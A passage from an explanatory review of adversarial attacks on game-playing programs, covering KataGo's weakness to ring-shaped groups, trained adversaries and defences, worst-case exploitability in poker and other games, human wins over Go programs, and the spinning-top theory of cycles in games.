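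If Wu is right, enough varied examples might solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues also consider this possible, but it has not been properly tested. KataGo's hand-made positions are varied but make up less than 1% of its games. The nine rounds used many more adversarial games, but each round added only one new adversary, which usually produced its own typical shape. Nobody knows how many kinds of ring a network must be trained on before it recognises rings in general.

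The defences have made attacks much harder for an attacker starting from an early checkpoint. The original adversary won 94% of games at 4,096 visits after about 1,200 GPU-days of training, while the atari adversary, after about 1,400, won only 4% against the ninth victim at the same number of visits. But anyone who already had a trained adversary could beat the May 2024 network with another 293 GPU-days of training.

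The cost of the nine rounds shows what a larger effort would involve.

| GPU-days in round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the victim | 61 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 38 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 282 |
| Training the adversary | 238 | 439 | 273 | 1,195 | 862 | 304 | 491 | 308 | 1,005 | 5,114 |

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. The ratio could probably be lower, since the researchers think they could have saved about 420 GPU-days in the fourth round by starting the adversary against a victim with less search. At an average of 600 GPU-days per round, the computing power used to train KataGo up to May 2024 would be enough for about 70 rounds, though nobody knows whether that many would remove the weakness.

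A defender would therefore gain most from a more efficient way to find attacks, because blocking each new one takes so little training. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training with populations of opponents, or updating the victim during an attack, which would remove the frozen target that the attack method depends on.

So far, none of the tested programs is as robust as a human player. There is also a problem with search, because the defended programs need a larger increase in search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves.

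### KataGo since May 2024

In May 2024 KataGo also began releasing networks with a larger, stronger design of 28 blocks and 512 channels. Tseng and colleagues didn't test these because they would have needed to update their attack software first. In March 2026 KataGo's training site added another strong network of this design, which an outside contributor had trained mostly on the project's public data.

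KataGo has since released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis at nearly the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. It includes no results for rings.

A few web searches in October 2026 found no published attempt to train an adversary against a KataGo network newer than May 2024, so it is unknown how well the current networks would resist one. Their greater strength is weak evidence that they would, because the May 2024 network was also stronger than its predecessors and still lost to a retrained adversary. The 2024 transformer experiment gives little reason to expect KataGo's new transformer design to solve the problem by itself. But the transformer in that experiment was much weaker than KataGo's and was never trained on hand-made ring positions, so the result may not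 apply to KataGo's. Go Magic's interview with Wu lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

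## Worst-case tests in poker, Stratego and other settings

KataGo's weakness could be specific to Go, or to the way KataGo learned. Poker is a useful comparison because many of the strongest poker programs use a method proven to converge. Researchers can also compute a program's worst case exactly in one version of poker and bound it in another.

### The exact worst case in limit poker

In heads-up Texas hold'em, two players each receive two private cards and bet over four rounds while five shared cards appear. Limit poker fixes the size of every bet, while no-limit poker allows any bet up to a player's remaining chips. A worst-case opponent knows how often the program would fold, call or raise with each possible hand, but not which hand it holds.

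Limit hold'em has about $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ game states, and visiting each once would take about ten years at three billion states per second. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) found a way to compute the best response without visiting them all.

The ordinary calculation works backwards from the ends of the game. At each end, it weights the program's possible cards by how likely the program was to reach that end with them. At each of the best responder's decisions, it keeps the action with the highest expected result. Johanson and colleagues reorganised this calculation around the bets and shared cards that an onlooker would see. The probabilities of the program's actions don't depend on which of 1,326 possible hands the best responder holds, so the calculation can look them up once rather than 1,326 times. Johanson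 and colleagues estimate that this change made the calculation about 110 times faster. Sorting the hands by strength made the comparisons at the end of the game another 7.7 times faster.

The tests covered more than three dozen strategies and took ten years of processor time in total. Most poker programs of the period solved a smaller game, called an abstraction, in which similar hands count as the same hand. Finer abstractions made programs less exploitable in practice, but a program with a better worst case didn't always do better in a tournament. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a later poker program, calls the relationship between match results and exploitability in limit poker "indiscernible".

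The poker program Polaris beat human professionals in 2008, but its exploitability was roughly a quarter of a bet per game, according to lecture slides from Swarthmore College. A program can therefore beat experts and still lose steadily to the strategy that best counters it.

More computing power eventually removed almost all of this weakness. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) reports that a program called Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em in 2015. The computation took more than 900 years of processor time, and the resulting strategy fills 11 terabytes. A game-playing program therefore needn't be exploitable, at least if the game is small enough for the program to store a separate strategy for every situation.

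### A lower bound for no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em can have more than $10^{160}$ decision points, compared with about $10^{14}$ in limit hold'em, so an exact best response is out of reach. Lisý and Bowling's alternative, called local best response, looks only one action ahead and needs no training. It plays ordinary hands against a program, and at each turn it does the following:

1. Update the probability of each hand the program might hold. At first, every possible hand is equally likely. After each of the program's actions, multiply the probability of each hand by how often the program would take that action with it, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.
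2. Compute the probability $w$ of having the better hand at the end, over all the shared cards still to come.
3. Compute the expected result of calling and of several bet sizes, assuming that neither player bets again.
4. Choose the action with the highest result, or fold if no result is above zero.

Let $P$ be the chips in the pot and $c$ the amount needed to call. The values of calling and of raising by $a$ are

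$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c$$

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\,[\,w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\,]$$

where $f$ is the probability that the program folds to the raise, and $w'$ is the probability of winning if it doesn't fold. Suppose, for example, that the pot is 10 chips, there is nothing to call, and $w$ is 0.4. Checking is worth 4 chips. If the program folds to a bet of 10 chips 60% of the time, and $w'$ is 0.25, then betting is worth $6 + 0.4 \times (5 - 7.5) = 5$ chips. Local best response bets, because the program folds too often.

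Local best response's average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability, and they can be well below the true value. For example, a player that always calls loses about 50 big blinds per hand to a perfect opponent when each side starts with 200 (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Local best response won only 34 big blinds per hand against this player because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed one half. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third betting round to bet, it won 49.

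They then tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. The top three programs that year had finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other. Local best response won several big blinds per hand against each program it was tested on. All four were therefore far more exploitable than a player that folds every hand, which loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand, the average of the two forced bets.

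Whereas KataGo misjudges rings, these poker programs make mistakes because they treat similar hands as identical. They sometimes call or fold with the wrong ones, and an opponent that tracks every card exactly can exploit those mistakes. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the loss to the way programs convert real bets into the few sizes they can handle, but Lisý and Bowling found that grouping similar hands accounted for considerably more of it. Since the top programs all used similar simplifications, matches among them probably revealed little of the problem, much as self-play hides an error that both sides share.

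Local best response uses each opponent's strategy to choose its actions, so it isn't a fixed player. These results therefore show high exploitability but don't establish a cycle. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, adds a test closer to the attacks on KataGo. In this test, a neural network trains against a frozen program and then plays it repeatedly. Unlike local best response, the network can plan more than one action ahead.

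### Training methods that aim for a low worst case

Researchers have designed several training methods to make programs less exploitable, but they have measured exploitability mostly in small games. They have reported only match results for the large games for which the methods are best known.

**Counterfactual regret minimisation** keeps a running total for each action in every situation. This total, the regret $R(a)$, is how much more the program would have won by always choosing action $a$ there, weighted by how often chance and the opponent would bring about that situation. A common rule for the next round is

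$$\sigma(a) = \frac{\max(R(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b),0)}$$

If the regrets are 6 for calling, 2 for raising and −3 for folding, the program calls with probability 3/4 and raises with probability 1/4. In limit poker, researchers could measure directly how exploitable the resulting programs were. The basic method is hard to use on large games because it has to go through the whole game repeatedly. *Beyond Reasoning* cites a dice game with seven dice between the players, in which one pass took 4.5 days for a single pair of dice rolls.

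**Policy-space response oracles** are a version of double oracle in which each new response is a neural network trained against the current mixture. The exact figures in the original paper were for Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with 936 distinct situations. Rudolph and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists the same game as the usual test for most methods of this kind.

**AlphaStar's league**, which DeepMind used for the video game StarCraft II, includes adversaries in training. Its main agents play against current and past members of the league, while exploiter agents train to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The main agents then learn from their losses to the exploiters. This resembles the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, except that the league trains many players at once. In 2019 DeepMind reported that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level on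 the game's public ranking. The ranking is based on wins and doesn't measure worst-case performance, which can't be computed exactly in StarCraft II.

**Regularised learning** addresses the tendency of self-play to go round in circles. DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, adds a penalty to the game's reward for moving too far from a reference strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that has shifted heavily towards paper would feel a pull back towards the reference, so its strategy can settle down. The reference itself then moves, and the process repeats, so the first reference doesn't fix the final result. A related method, magnetic mirror descent, shows the idea in one formula:

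$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}[q(A)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

Here $q(A)$ is the value of action $A$, and KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first term favours actions with higher values, the second keeps the new strategy close to the reference $\rho$, and the third keeps it close to the current strategy $\pi_t$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\eta$ set how strongly the second and third terms count.

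*Beyond Reasoning* describes DeepNash as having approximated an equilibrium in Stratego. However, Rudolph and colleagues' survey lists no exact exploitability figure for DeepNash. It lists only results from Stratego itself, which is too large for exploitability to be calculated exactly. In 2025 another team announced a superhuman Stratego program that also searches during play.

Rudolph and colleagues computed exact exploitability for several of these methods in their hidden-move versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn. The first three rows of the table give results after 512 rounds for methods that store a separate strategy for every situation. The last two give results for neural networks after ten million training steps.

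| Method | Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 0.193 | 0.102 | 0.287 |
| Regret minimisation | 0.030 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| Regret minimisation, improved (CFR+) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Magnetic mirror descent | about 0.20 | about 0.14 | – |
| Policy-space response oracles (median of 50 settings) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

(The figures for magnetic mirror descent are estimates from a check of the software.)

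An exploitability of 0.20 means that the best response wins about 60% of games if there are no draws. The improved form of regret minimisation has almost no exploitability, but it needs a table of the whole game. Among the neural methods, response oracles did badly even though double oracle has a convergence guarantee. Training each new network for longer made the results worse, perhaps because fewer networks then fit within the fixed budget. A larger budget might have changed the results, since preliminary runs suggested that all the methods were still improving at ten million steps.

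### Recent tests of trained programs

Magnetic mirror descent was among the policy-gradient methods that did well in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison. The best average results came with a bonus for randomness between 0.05 and 0.2. Popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default, which may be why earlier studies underrated these methods. Matches between the trained programs ranked them much as exploitability did, unlike in limit poker. Head-to-head results can therefore be a fair guide to the worst case in some games, but identifying those games requires calculating exploitability.

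In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) improved on these methods by removing a source of noise. The usual method estimates how good an action was from what happened afterwards, which partly depends on the random actions the players chose later. Their method averages over those later choices. In three games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, it lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with carefully tuned alternatives.

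In no-limit hold'em, Fan and Farina could report only match results. Their program beat the 2022 version of Slumbot, a well-known poker program, by 0.033 ± 0.019 big blinds per hand over a million hands. They don't call this a decisive win. The result is also little evidence about the worst case, because local best response beat Slumbot's 2016 version by more than 0.75 big blinds per hand.

Trained adversaries provide more direct evidence in Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how many times a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. *Beyond Reasoning* introduces Solly, a program that learned by self-play using DeepNash's method. In the two-player game with three digits each, Solly won 48% of 100 hands against elite human players and 44% of 1,000 hands against an adversary trained only to beat it. With a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1, the adversary averaged about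 0.12 per hand, compared with about 0.94 per game for the cyclic adversary against KataGo.

That difference may be partly due to the size of the game, since Solly could train on a much larger share of the situations in this small version of Liar's Poker than KataGo can in Go. The attack was also modest, as each adversary used a small network and trained for a million steps, although a network with layers four times as wide did no better.

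The researchers repeated the test with three players, one adversary against two copies of Solly. The adversary gained about 1.0 unit per round against a barely trained Solly and about 0.25 against later versions. Winning every round on its own bid would have earned it 2. More self-play therefore made Solly harder to exploit, at least by this kind of adversary. But a strategy's worst case is harder to interpret with three players, because an equilibrium no longer guarantees a minimum result. Two opponents could also cooperate against Solly, which this test didn't cover.

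Other claims of superhuman play still rest on matches alone. Fog of War chess is a version of chess in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describe Obscuro, a program that plays it by searching during the game. The main results were:

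- 85.1% against the previous best program, over 1,000 games
- 97 wins in 100 games against human players of varying strength
- 16 wins and 4 losses against the top-ranked human, who had a night to study the first ten games

The last result is good evidence that Obscuro is superhuman in the usual sense. One night of study also gave a strong player some chance to look for weaknesses, but that is a much weaker test than training an adversary for thousands of games, which the reported experiments did not do. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses separate evaluations for Elo ratings and exploitability in fighting video games.

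Obscuro's limit on its own randomness is a specific reason to want such a test. Its search produces a mixture of moves, but the program then keeps at most three of them, and often only one. The limit helped in ordinary matches, where Obscuro scored 70.2% against a copy without it. But less randomness can also make a player easier to predict. Lisý and Bowling expected the winner of the 2016 poker competition to be highly exploitable because its developers had removed randomness in a similar way to save disk space. Obscuro mixes moves only when it calculates that doing so is safe. Nobody has shown that the limit makes it exploitable, but we can't tell from its match results whether it does.

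### Chess and Go against perfect endgame play

Chess would be the closest comparison with Go, because both players see the whole board and the best programs are far stronger than any human. But there is little evidence from adversaries trained against top chess engines. The chess studies reviewed in *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) instead compare engines with tables of perfect play for positions with few pieces left.

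One of these studies tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. More training and deeper search helped it find perfect moves, but some endgames with only five pieces were far too hard for its strongest network, even with deep search. In a few positions, the network's own choice was correct, but a small search replaced it with a wrong move. An earlier study of Awari, a board game that researchers have solved completely, had similar results. The two best programs, which people had assumed to be almost perfect, chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

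Husna and Müller ran this kind of test on KataGo, using Go endgames that split into small, independent areas surrounded by safe stones. An exact solver can analyse each area separately and then work out the best order in which to play them. The researchers began with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. White moves first in each problem and wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly. They also used modified versions with clearer boundaries between the areas, and made easier positions by playing some problems out perfectly or removing parts of one problem.

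The table shows how often KataGo chose a winning move, averaged over five runs.

| Positions | Number | Small network, 100 visits | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Reduced versions of one problem | 371 | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

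With 100 visits, the strong network failed to find a winning move in about a quarter of the original problems. Those problems usually have only one or two winning moves, while many of the easier positions have between four and ten. In the positions from perfect games that have a single best type of move, KataGo found a winning move 97.6% of the time but a move of the best type only 85.0% of the time. This is unsurprising because KataGo learned mainly to win, and it can do that with any winning move.

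KataGo, using 500 visits per move, also played the solver from winning positions. It kept the win in 90.8% of games starting from perfect-game positions and in all games starting from the reduced problem. The solver plays perfectly but does not choose moves to trap KataGo, so an opponent trained on how KataGo plays might have beaten it more often.

More search didn't always help. With the strong network, the success rate rose and then fell as the researchers increased the search to 102,400 visits. In one problem, KataGo favoured a winning move after about 1,600 visits but returned to a losing one with more search. In another, it still chose a losing move after more than 200,000 visits, nearly all of which went into that move. Husna and Müller found that the network had trouble with long corridors of nearly equal value and often favoured a simple capture worth slightly less. As with the rings,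 the search relies on a network that can't distinguish good moves from bad ones.

These errors would be much harder for an opponent to exploit than the rings. Each one loses very few points, and it changes the result only because the problems are balanced to within half a point. To benefit, an opponent would have to stay almost level with KataGo until the endgame, which takes a very strong Go player. The cyclic adversary, by contrast, can fall far behind and still win by capturing one huge group.

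## Human players against the top programs

People have also beaten the top programs, without the network access or the many thousands of practice games that the trained adversaries had. Kellin Pelrine won by copying the cyclic attack, a test of whether a human can force a known mistake. Shin Jin-seo won in July 2026 with two handicap stones and ordinary strong play, so his games give some idea of how far the best human is behind KataGo when nobody is trying to trick it.

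### The cyclic attack by hand

Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's game records, and he played without computer help. He has to trap the ring and also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Pelrine played his longest series on the Go server KGS against JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo with no connection to the research team. The bot was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest bot available on the server at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. According to *Human games*, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. The 95% interval for his win rate is 68% to 99.8%, so 15 games are enough to show that he usually beats this bot. Wang and colleagues don't say how many visits the bot used.

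Pelrine also gave the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, and won every time. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional who received nine stones would beat any opponent, human or program, in virtually every game. The nine stones made the attack slightly harder to set up because they surrounded Pelrine's bait, the small group inside the bot's ring, from the start. By move 141 he had closed his own ring around the bot's, but his ring was full of defects, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured some of the stones around it. The bot did neither, and resigned at move 227.

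The number of visits is known for two other wins, one over KataGo and one over Leela Zero. Both programs used 100,000 visits per move, a setting at which even top professionals normally can't beat them. KataGo used a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament, and it was probably at least as strong as "Latest". By move 95 Pelrine had arranged the stones so that completing the ring was KataGo's best move. KataGo's mistake was failing to rescue the ring later, and it resigned at move 210.

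Against Leela Zero, Pelrine took a bigger risk by passing up a safe connecting move at move 95 to try to surround the ring. He succeeded, but Leela Zero could still have saved itself by capturing one of the surrounding groups, which it failed to do in time. *Human games* shows one win over each program at 100,000 visits but doesn't give the number of attempts. Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, which is better evidence of how often the attack works on that program.

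These wins show that a person can learn the idea of the attack from one program's games and adapt it to another program. The attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or on access to the opponent's network. Other players have also used it to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, according to Wang and colleagues, who give no names, scores or settings. Without a count of the losses, these wins show that each program has the weakness, but not how reliably a human can exploit it. Tencent never released FineArt, so its defeat indicates that an attacker could learn the method on an open program and use it against a closed one.

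### Hand-played attacks on the defended programs

Pelrine later tried the same thing against programs with defences, again studying the adversaries' games first and playing without computer help. Tseng and colleagues report both his wins and his failures.

| Attack he copied | Opponent | Visits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift attack | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | Won |
| Gift attack | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 and 512 | Several attempts, no wins |
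| Ring attack found against the December 2023 network | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| Big adversary's ring attack | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Ring attack similar to the original adversary's | Transformer | 65,536 | Won |

Pelrine found it easy to get KataGo to give away stones when it searched with one visit, but hard to keep the game close enough for the loss to change the winner. When KataGo searched more, he also had to balance the value of moves all over the board to keep its local search within the narrow range in which the attack works. The trained adversary can do this at 512 visits, probably because it can query KataGo's network and predict its moves much more precisely than a human can.

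The ring attack that took Pelrine more than 20 attempts requires several carefully built shapes. In the game he won, his last threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, so KataGo may not have examined its effect on the ring. KataGo plays the same losing reply in that position with 4,096 visits. The trained adversary doesn't seem to use such double threats, so Pelrine may have won partly by his own method while missing some of what makes the adversary's version work.

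The big adversary's attack was much easier to copy. Pelrine needed an inside group that was large, but not so large that KataGo could invade it or link the ring to its other stones. He beat the December 2023 network on his third attempt, even though the network used eight times as many visits as in the previous attack. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since he had already lost to the same network many times and the network couldn't learn from those games.

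The transformer was the easiest program to beat with these ring attacks, and it played in the same setup that had won two of three games against professionals. Pelrine gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so the transformer would have had to respond to the danger early to escape. The published results include no hand-played games against KataGo's May 2024 network or the final victim from the nine rounds of attack and defence, so it is unclear whether a human could beat the most heavily defended programs this way.

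### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin's match against KataGo in Seoul was the first major contest between a human and a Go program since the AlphaGo matches of 2016 and 2017. He started each game with two handicap stones, which gave him a lead of roughly 18 points.

| Game | Date | Winner | Margin | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 or 299, depending on the report |
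| 3 | 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin planned to protect the lead. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, he put his chances below 10% if a game turned into a fight and at 60 to 70% if he could take it into the endgame. When he practised with a two-stone handicap against a program of similar strength to KataGo, he lost every game at first but began to win more as he prepared.

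In the first game, KataGo's second move approached Shin's corner from an unusual distance. Shin told Son, a reporter for a Seoul newspaper, that he thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but it made his month of preparation useless. At move 103 he tried to split White's stones, and the estimated odds turned against him for the first time. KataGo then captured five stones in the lower right, and Shin was almost 29 points behind when he resigned.

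In the second game, the players followed a known opening sequence for more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) identifies it as the flying dagger, the opening that Ryan Li had used to beat the transformer. Shin wanted to leave KataGo less room to catch up, but he departed from his plan at move 102 by cutting a large white group in two. The Korea JoongAng Daily says that fight secured his advantage, although KataGo kept closing the gap and Shin said that at one point he expected to lose.

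Shin won the third game comfortably. He spent two minutes and 25 seconds on his first move, choosing a corner position that avoided the sequences he had studied. The game involved little fighting. His estimated chance of winning stayed above 95% throughout according to The Korea Times, or above 99% according to *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨* in the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun.

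None of this suggests that Shin could beat KataGo without a handicap. He said before the match that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", but that a three-stone handicap would make him the favourite. Afterwards he told reporters that careful defence wouldn't be enough in an even game because he would have no lead to defend, so he would have to return to his usual fighting style and try to complicate the game. In NOWnews' *人類的逆襲！圍棋世界第一申真諝2：1逆轉擊敗最強AI「KataGo」*, he says that winning with two stones while giving KataGo two or three points would be very hard but not impossible.

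Shin was right to be cautious about repeating the result, because two wins in three games are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Still, the match suggests that the gap is smaller than the six stones some analysts had thought a top human might need. A player who needed six stones would very rarely win two games out of three with only two stones.

### What the reports say about KataGo's settings

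The reports describe KataGo's hardware but don't identify which network it used. Kyunghyang Shinmun says that the online Go platform Tygem built a system with four RTX 3090 graphics cards, and that KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds a move. According to Yangcheng Evening News, KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

According to the Korea JoongAng Daily, KataGo could reportedly consider 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds. If these are visits, KataGo searched about six times as much as in the usual 4,096-visit tests, and far more than it needs to be superhuman. But competition settings allow far more search than this, so KataGo can probably play somewhat better than it did in this match.

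The reports also don't say whether the organisers used KataGo's setting for handicap games, which makes it play as if its opponent were weaker. This matters because Shin started each game far ahead, and he thought KataGo's weakness was that it was "too perfect" and didn't take desperate risks when behind. A program that models its opponent as equally strong won't favour a risky move that works only if the opponent makes a mistake. With different settings, the same network might have been harder to beat.

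Shin could also study KataGo for months and change his approach after losing the first game, while KataGo stayed the same throughout the match. Any human has this advantage against a fixed program. His preparation still differed greatly from victim-play, because he was learning to play well against a program he couldn't trick. NOWnews' *圍棋「最強AI」為何輸了？* reports that he has said studying KataGo helped him become the world's top player.

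Pelrine gave a KataGo bot nine stones and won, while Shin received two and lost a game. Shin's handicap gives some indication of how well he and KataGo play Go, but Pelrine's mostly reflects how many points KataGo loses when it misjudges a ring of stones. If both handicaps measured the same kind of strength, the results would suggest that Pelrine is about eleven stones stronger than Shin, and the differences in programs and settings can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

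### Ke Jie's claim

Before the match, Shin said that in AlphaGo's time players could lure programs into mistakes with clever moves, but that they now had to rely on skill. According to the newspaper column Kyunghyang Shinmun's *[여적]신공지능*, Lee Sedol similarly said on television in April 2026 that the famous move that won him his one game against AlphaGo was a trick, which he tried because he couldn't win normally.

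The Chinese champion Ke Jie lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017, and once said that he wouldn't be confident even with a three-stone handicap. In August 2026, a month after Shin's match, he claimed on a livestream that people can now more or less beat the strongest Go programs by "pretending to be an idiot". By his account, the human plays chaotic moves, the program follows along, and its position slowly gets worse. Ke said that this works even if the program starts with nine extra stones, but that it exploits a bug and isn't a sign of real strength.

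These remarks come from *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-uploaded post on the Chinese news site ifeng. It includes no game records, scores or program settings, so readers can't check whether Ke has beaten a current program like this himself. He says the idea came from researchers who used very weak programs to beat strong ones, and that people then found humans could do the same. This sounds like the work of Wang and colleagues, and the nine stones also match Pelrine's game. Ke may therefore have been describing those results, in which case his remarks aren't independent evidence for them.

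Pelrine's games support part of the claim. A human can play moves that look bad, give the program nine stones and still win. But chaotic play isn't enough, since none of the untrained scripts that Wang and colleagues tried worked well once Latest used even four visits. The human has to build a particular kind of position without falling too far behind elsewhere. The newest KataGo network that Pelrine is known to have beaten dates from December 2023, so his games don't show that the method works against "the strongest programs" of 2026.

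Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug in 2017. That is possible, since similar programs misjudge rings, but nobody outside DeepMind can test it.

### Earlier cases in chess and Dota 2

Chess players used "anti-computer" strategies long before anyone trained an adversary. The programs of the time were excellent at short tactics but poor at detecting plans that took dozens of moves. A human could lock the pawns together to limit tactics, then slowly prepare an attack. Garry Kasparov won a game this way against the program X3D Fritz in 2003, in a match that ended 2–2. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then one of the strongest chess engines, in a blocked blitz game that lasted 271 moves. As with the rings in Go, the danger lay too far ahead for the search to find. But both men were among the world's best players, so their wins relied on a great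 deal of ordinary skill as well as knowledge of a weakness.

Unlike most of these cases, the public games against OpenAI Five were all counted. OpenAI Five is a program that controls a team of five characters in the video game Dota 2. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in a version of the game with a reduced choice of characters, and OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days. OpenAI reported that the program won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once.

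Luck probably doesn't explain so many repeat wins. After their first wins, the 29 teams won another 13 games between them. If their chance of winning had been the overall average of about 0.6%, that would have taken roughly 2,200 more games, nearly a third of all the games in the event. Some of these teams must have had a much better chance than average. They may have been stronger, or they may have found a strategy that kept working, but the totals don't show which. The 42 losses alone would make OpenAI Five look much weaker than it was, but its 99.4% win rate would be a poor guide to its next game against a team that had already learned how to beat it.

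## How often cycles appear in records of play

KataGo, its adversary and a human amateur form a cycle, but one example can't show how common cycles are among strong players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that games in general have many cycles at middling skill and few near the top. Later studies looked for this pattern in records of games between people.

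### The spinning-top hypothesis

All the possible strategies for a game can be pictured as forming the shape of a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and the width at each height represents the number of cycles among strategies of roughly that strength. The shape is wide in the middle and narrows to a point at both ends.

The argument for this shape starts from what makes a game worth playing. People who practise expect to start beating less experienced players, so general skill must matter a lot. A good game also offers different styles, each strong against some and weak against others, as with openings in chess and Go. Czarnecki and colleagues expect style to matter less as players improve, until results at the highest level depend almost entirely on skill. The bottom of the shape consists of strategies for losing, very few of which lose to every other strategy.

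If this is right, a program that is already strong would face few cycles, so simple self-play might be enough to keep improving it. A weaker program would need to train against a varied group of opponents.

### What the theorem proves

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that very long cycles exist in many games. They don't prove that cycles become rare near the top, and they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish the spinning-top shape.

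In the proof, a strategy is a rule that gives exactly one move for every position. Suppose each player can send the other $n$ bits through its choice of moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Then for any table of wins and losses between $\lfloor 2^n \rfloor$ players, there are strategies that produce exactly those results. Each player first encodes its own number in its moves and reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves. It then looks up the pair in the table and plays to win or lose accordingly. If the table contains a cycle through all the players, their strategies form the same cycle in the game.

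In Go, Black can fill the 180 points on one half of the board while White fills the other half, leaving only the centre empty. The order in which a player places 180 stones can carry about 1,000 bits, which is enough to identify the player's strategy among $2^{1000}$. Black then resigns if a fixed table of results lists Black's strategy as losing to White's. Otherwise Black plays in the centre, which captures all of White's stones. Since the table can contain any set of results, Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In tic-tac-toe, players can convey 5.58 bits, which is enough for any table of 47 strategies.

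No sensible player would use these strategies. They aren't really designed to win, so they belong in the middle of the spinning top. The theorem shows that the middle is at least this wide, but it doesn't limit the width anywhere else.

A calculation for tic-tac-toe comes closer to testing the hypothesis. When every strategy must search a certain number of moves ahead, the cycle length that the theorem guarantees falls quickly as that number rises. But this length is a minimum, so longer cycles could still exist among strategies that search deeply.

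### Nash clusters

To look for the shape in data, Czarnecki and colleagues sort players into Nash clusters. They find the Nash equilibrium of a table of results, which is a mixture of the players that no player in the table can beat on average. If there are several equilibria, they take the one that spreads its probability most evenly. The players with a positive probability form the first cluster. They then remove those players and repeat until nobody is left. Earlier clusters are stronger, and a larger cluster indicates that the game is more non-transitive at that level.

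Here is an invented example with five players, where +1 means that the player in the row always beats the player in the column.

| | S | A | B | C | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S** | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **A** | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| **B** | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **C** | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **W** | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

S beats everyone, so the equilibrium is to choose S every time, and S forms the first cluster alone. Without S, the equilibrium is to choose A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, because they form a cycle and all beat W. These three form the second cluster, and W forms the third. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, widest in the middle like a spinning top.

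Czarnecki and colleagues prove that each cluster at least breaks even against every later one when both sides use their best mixture of members. A single member of an earlier cluster can still lose to a member of a later one.

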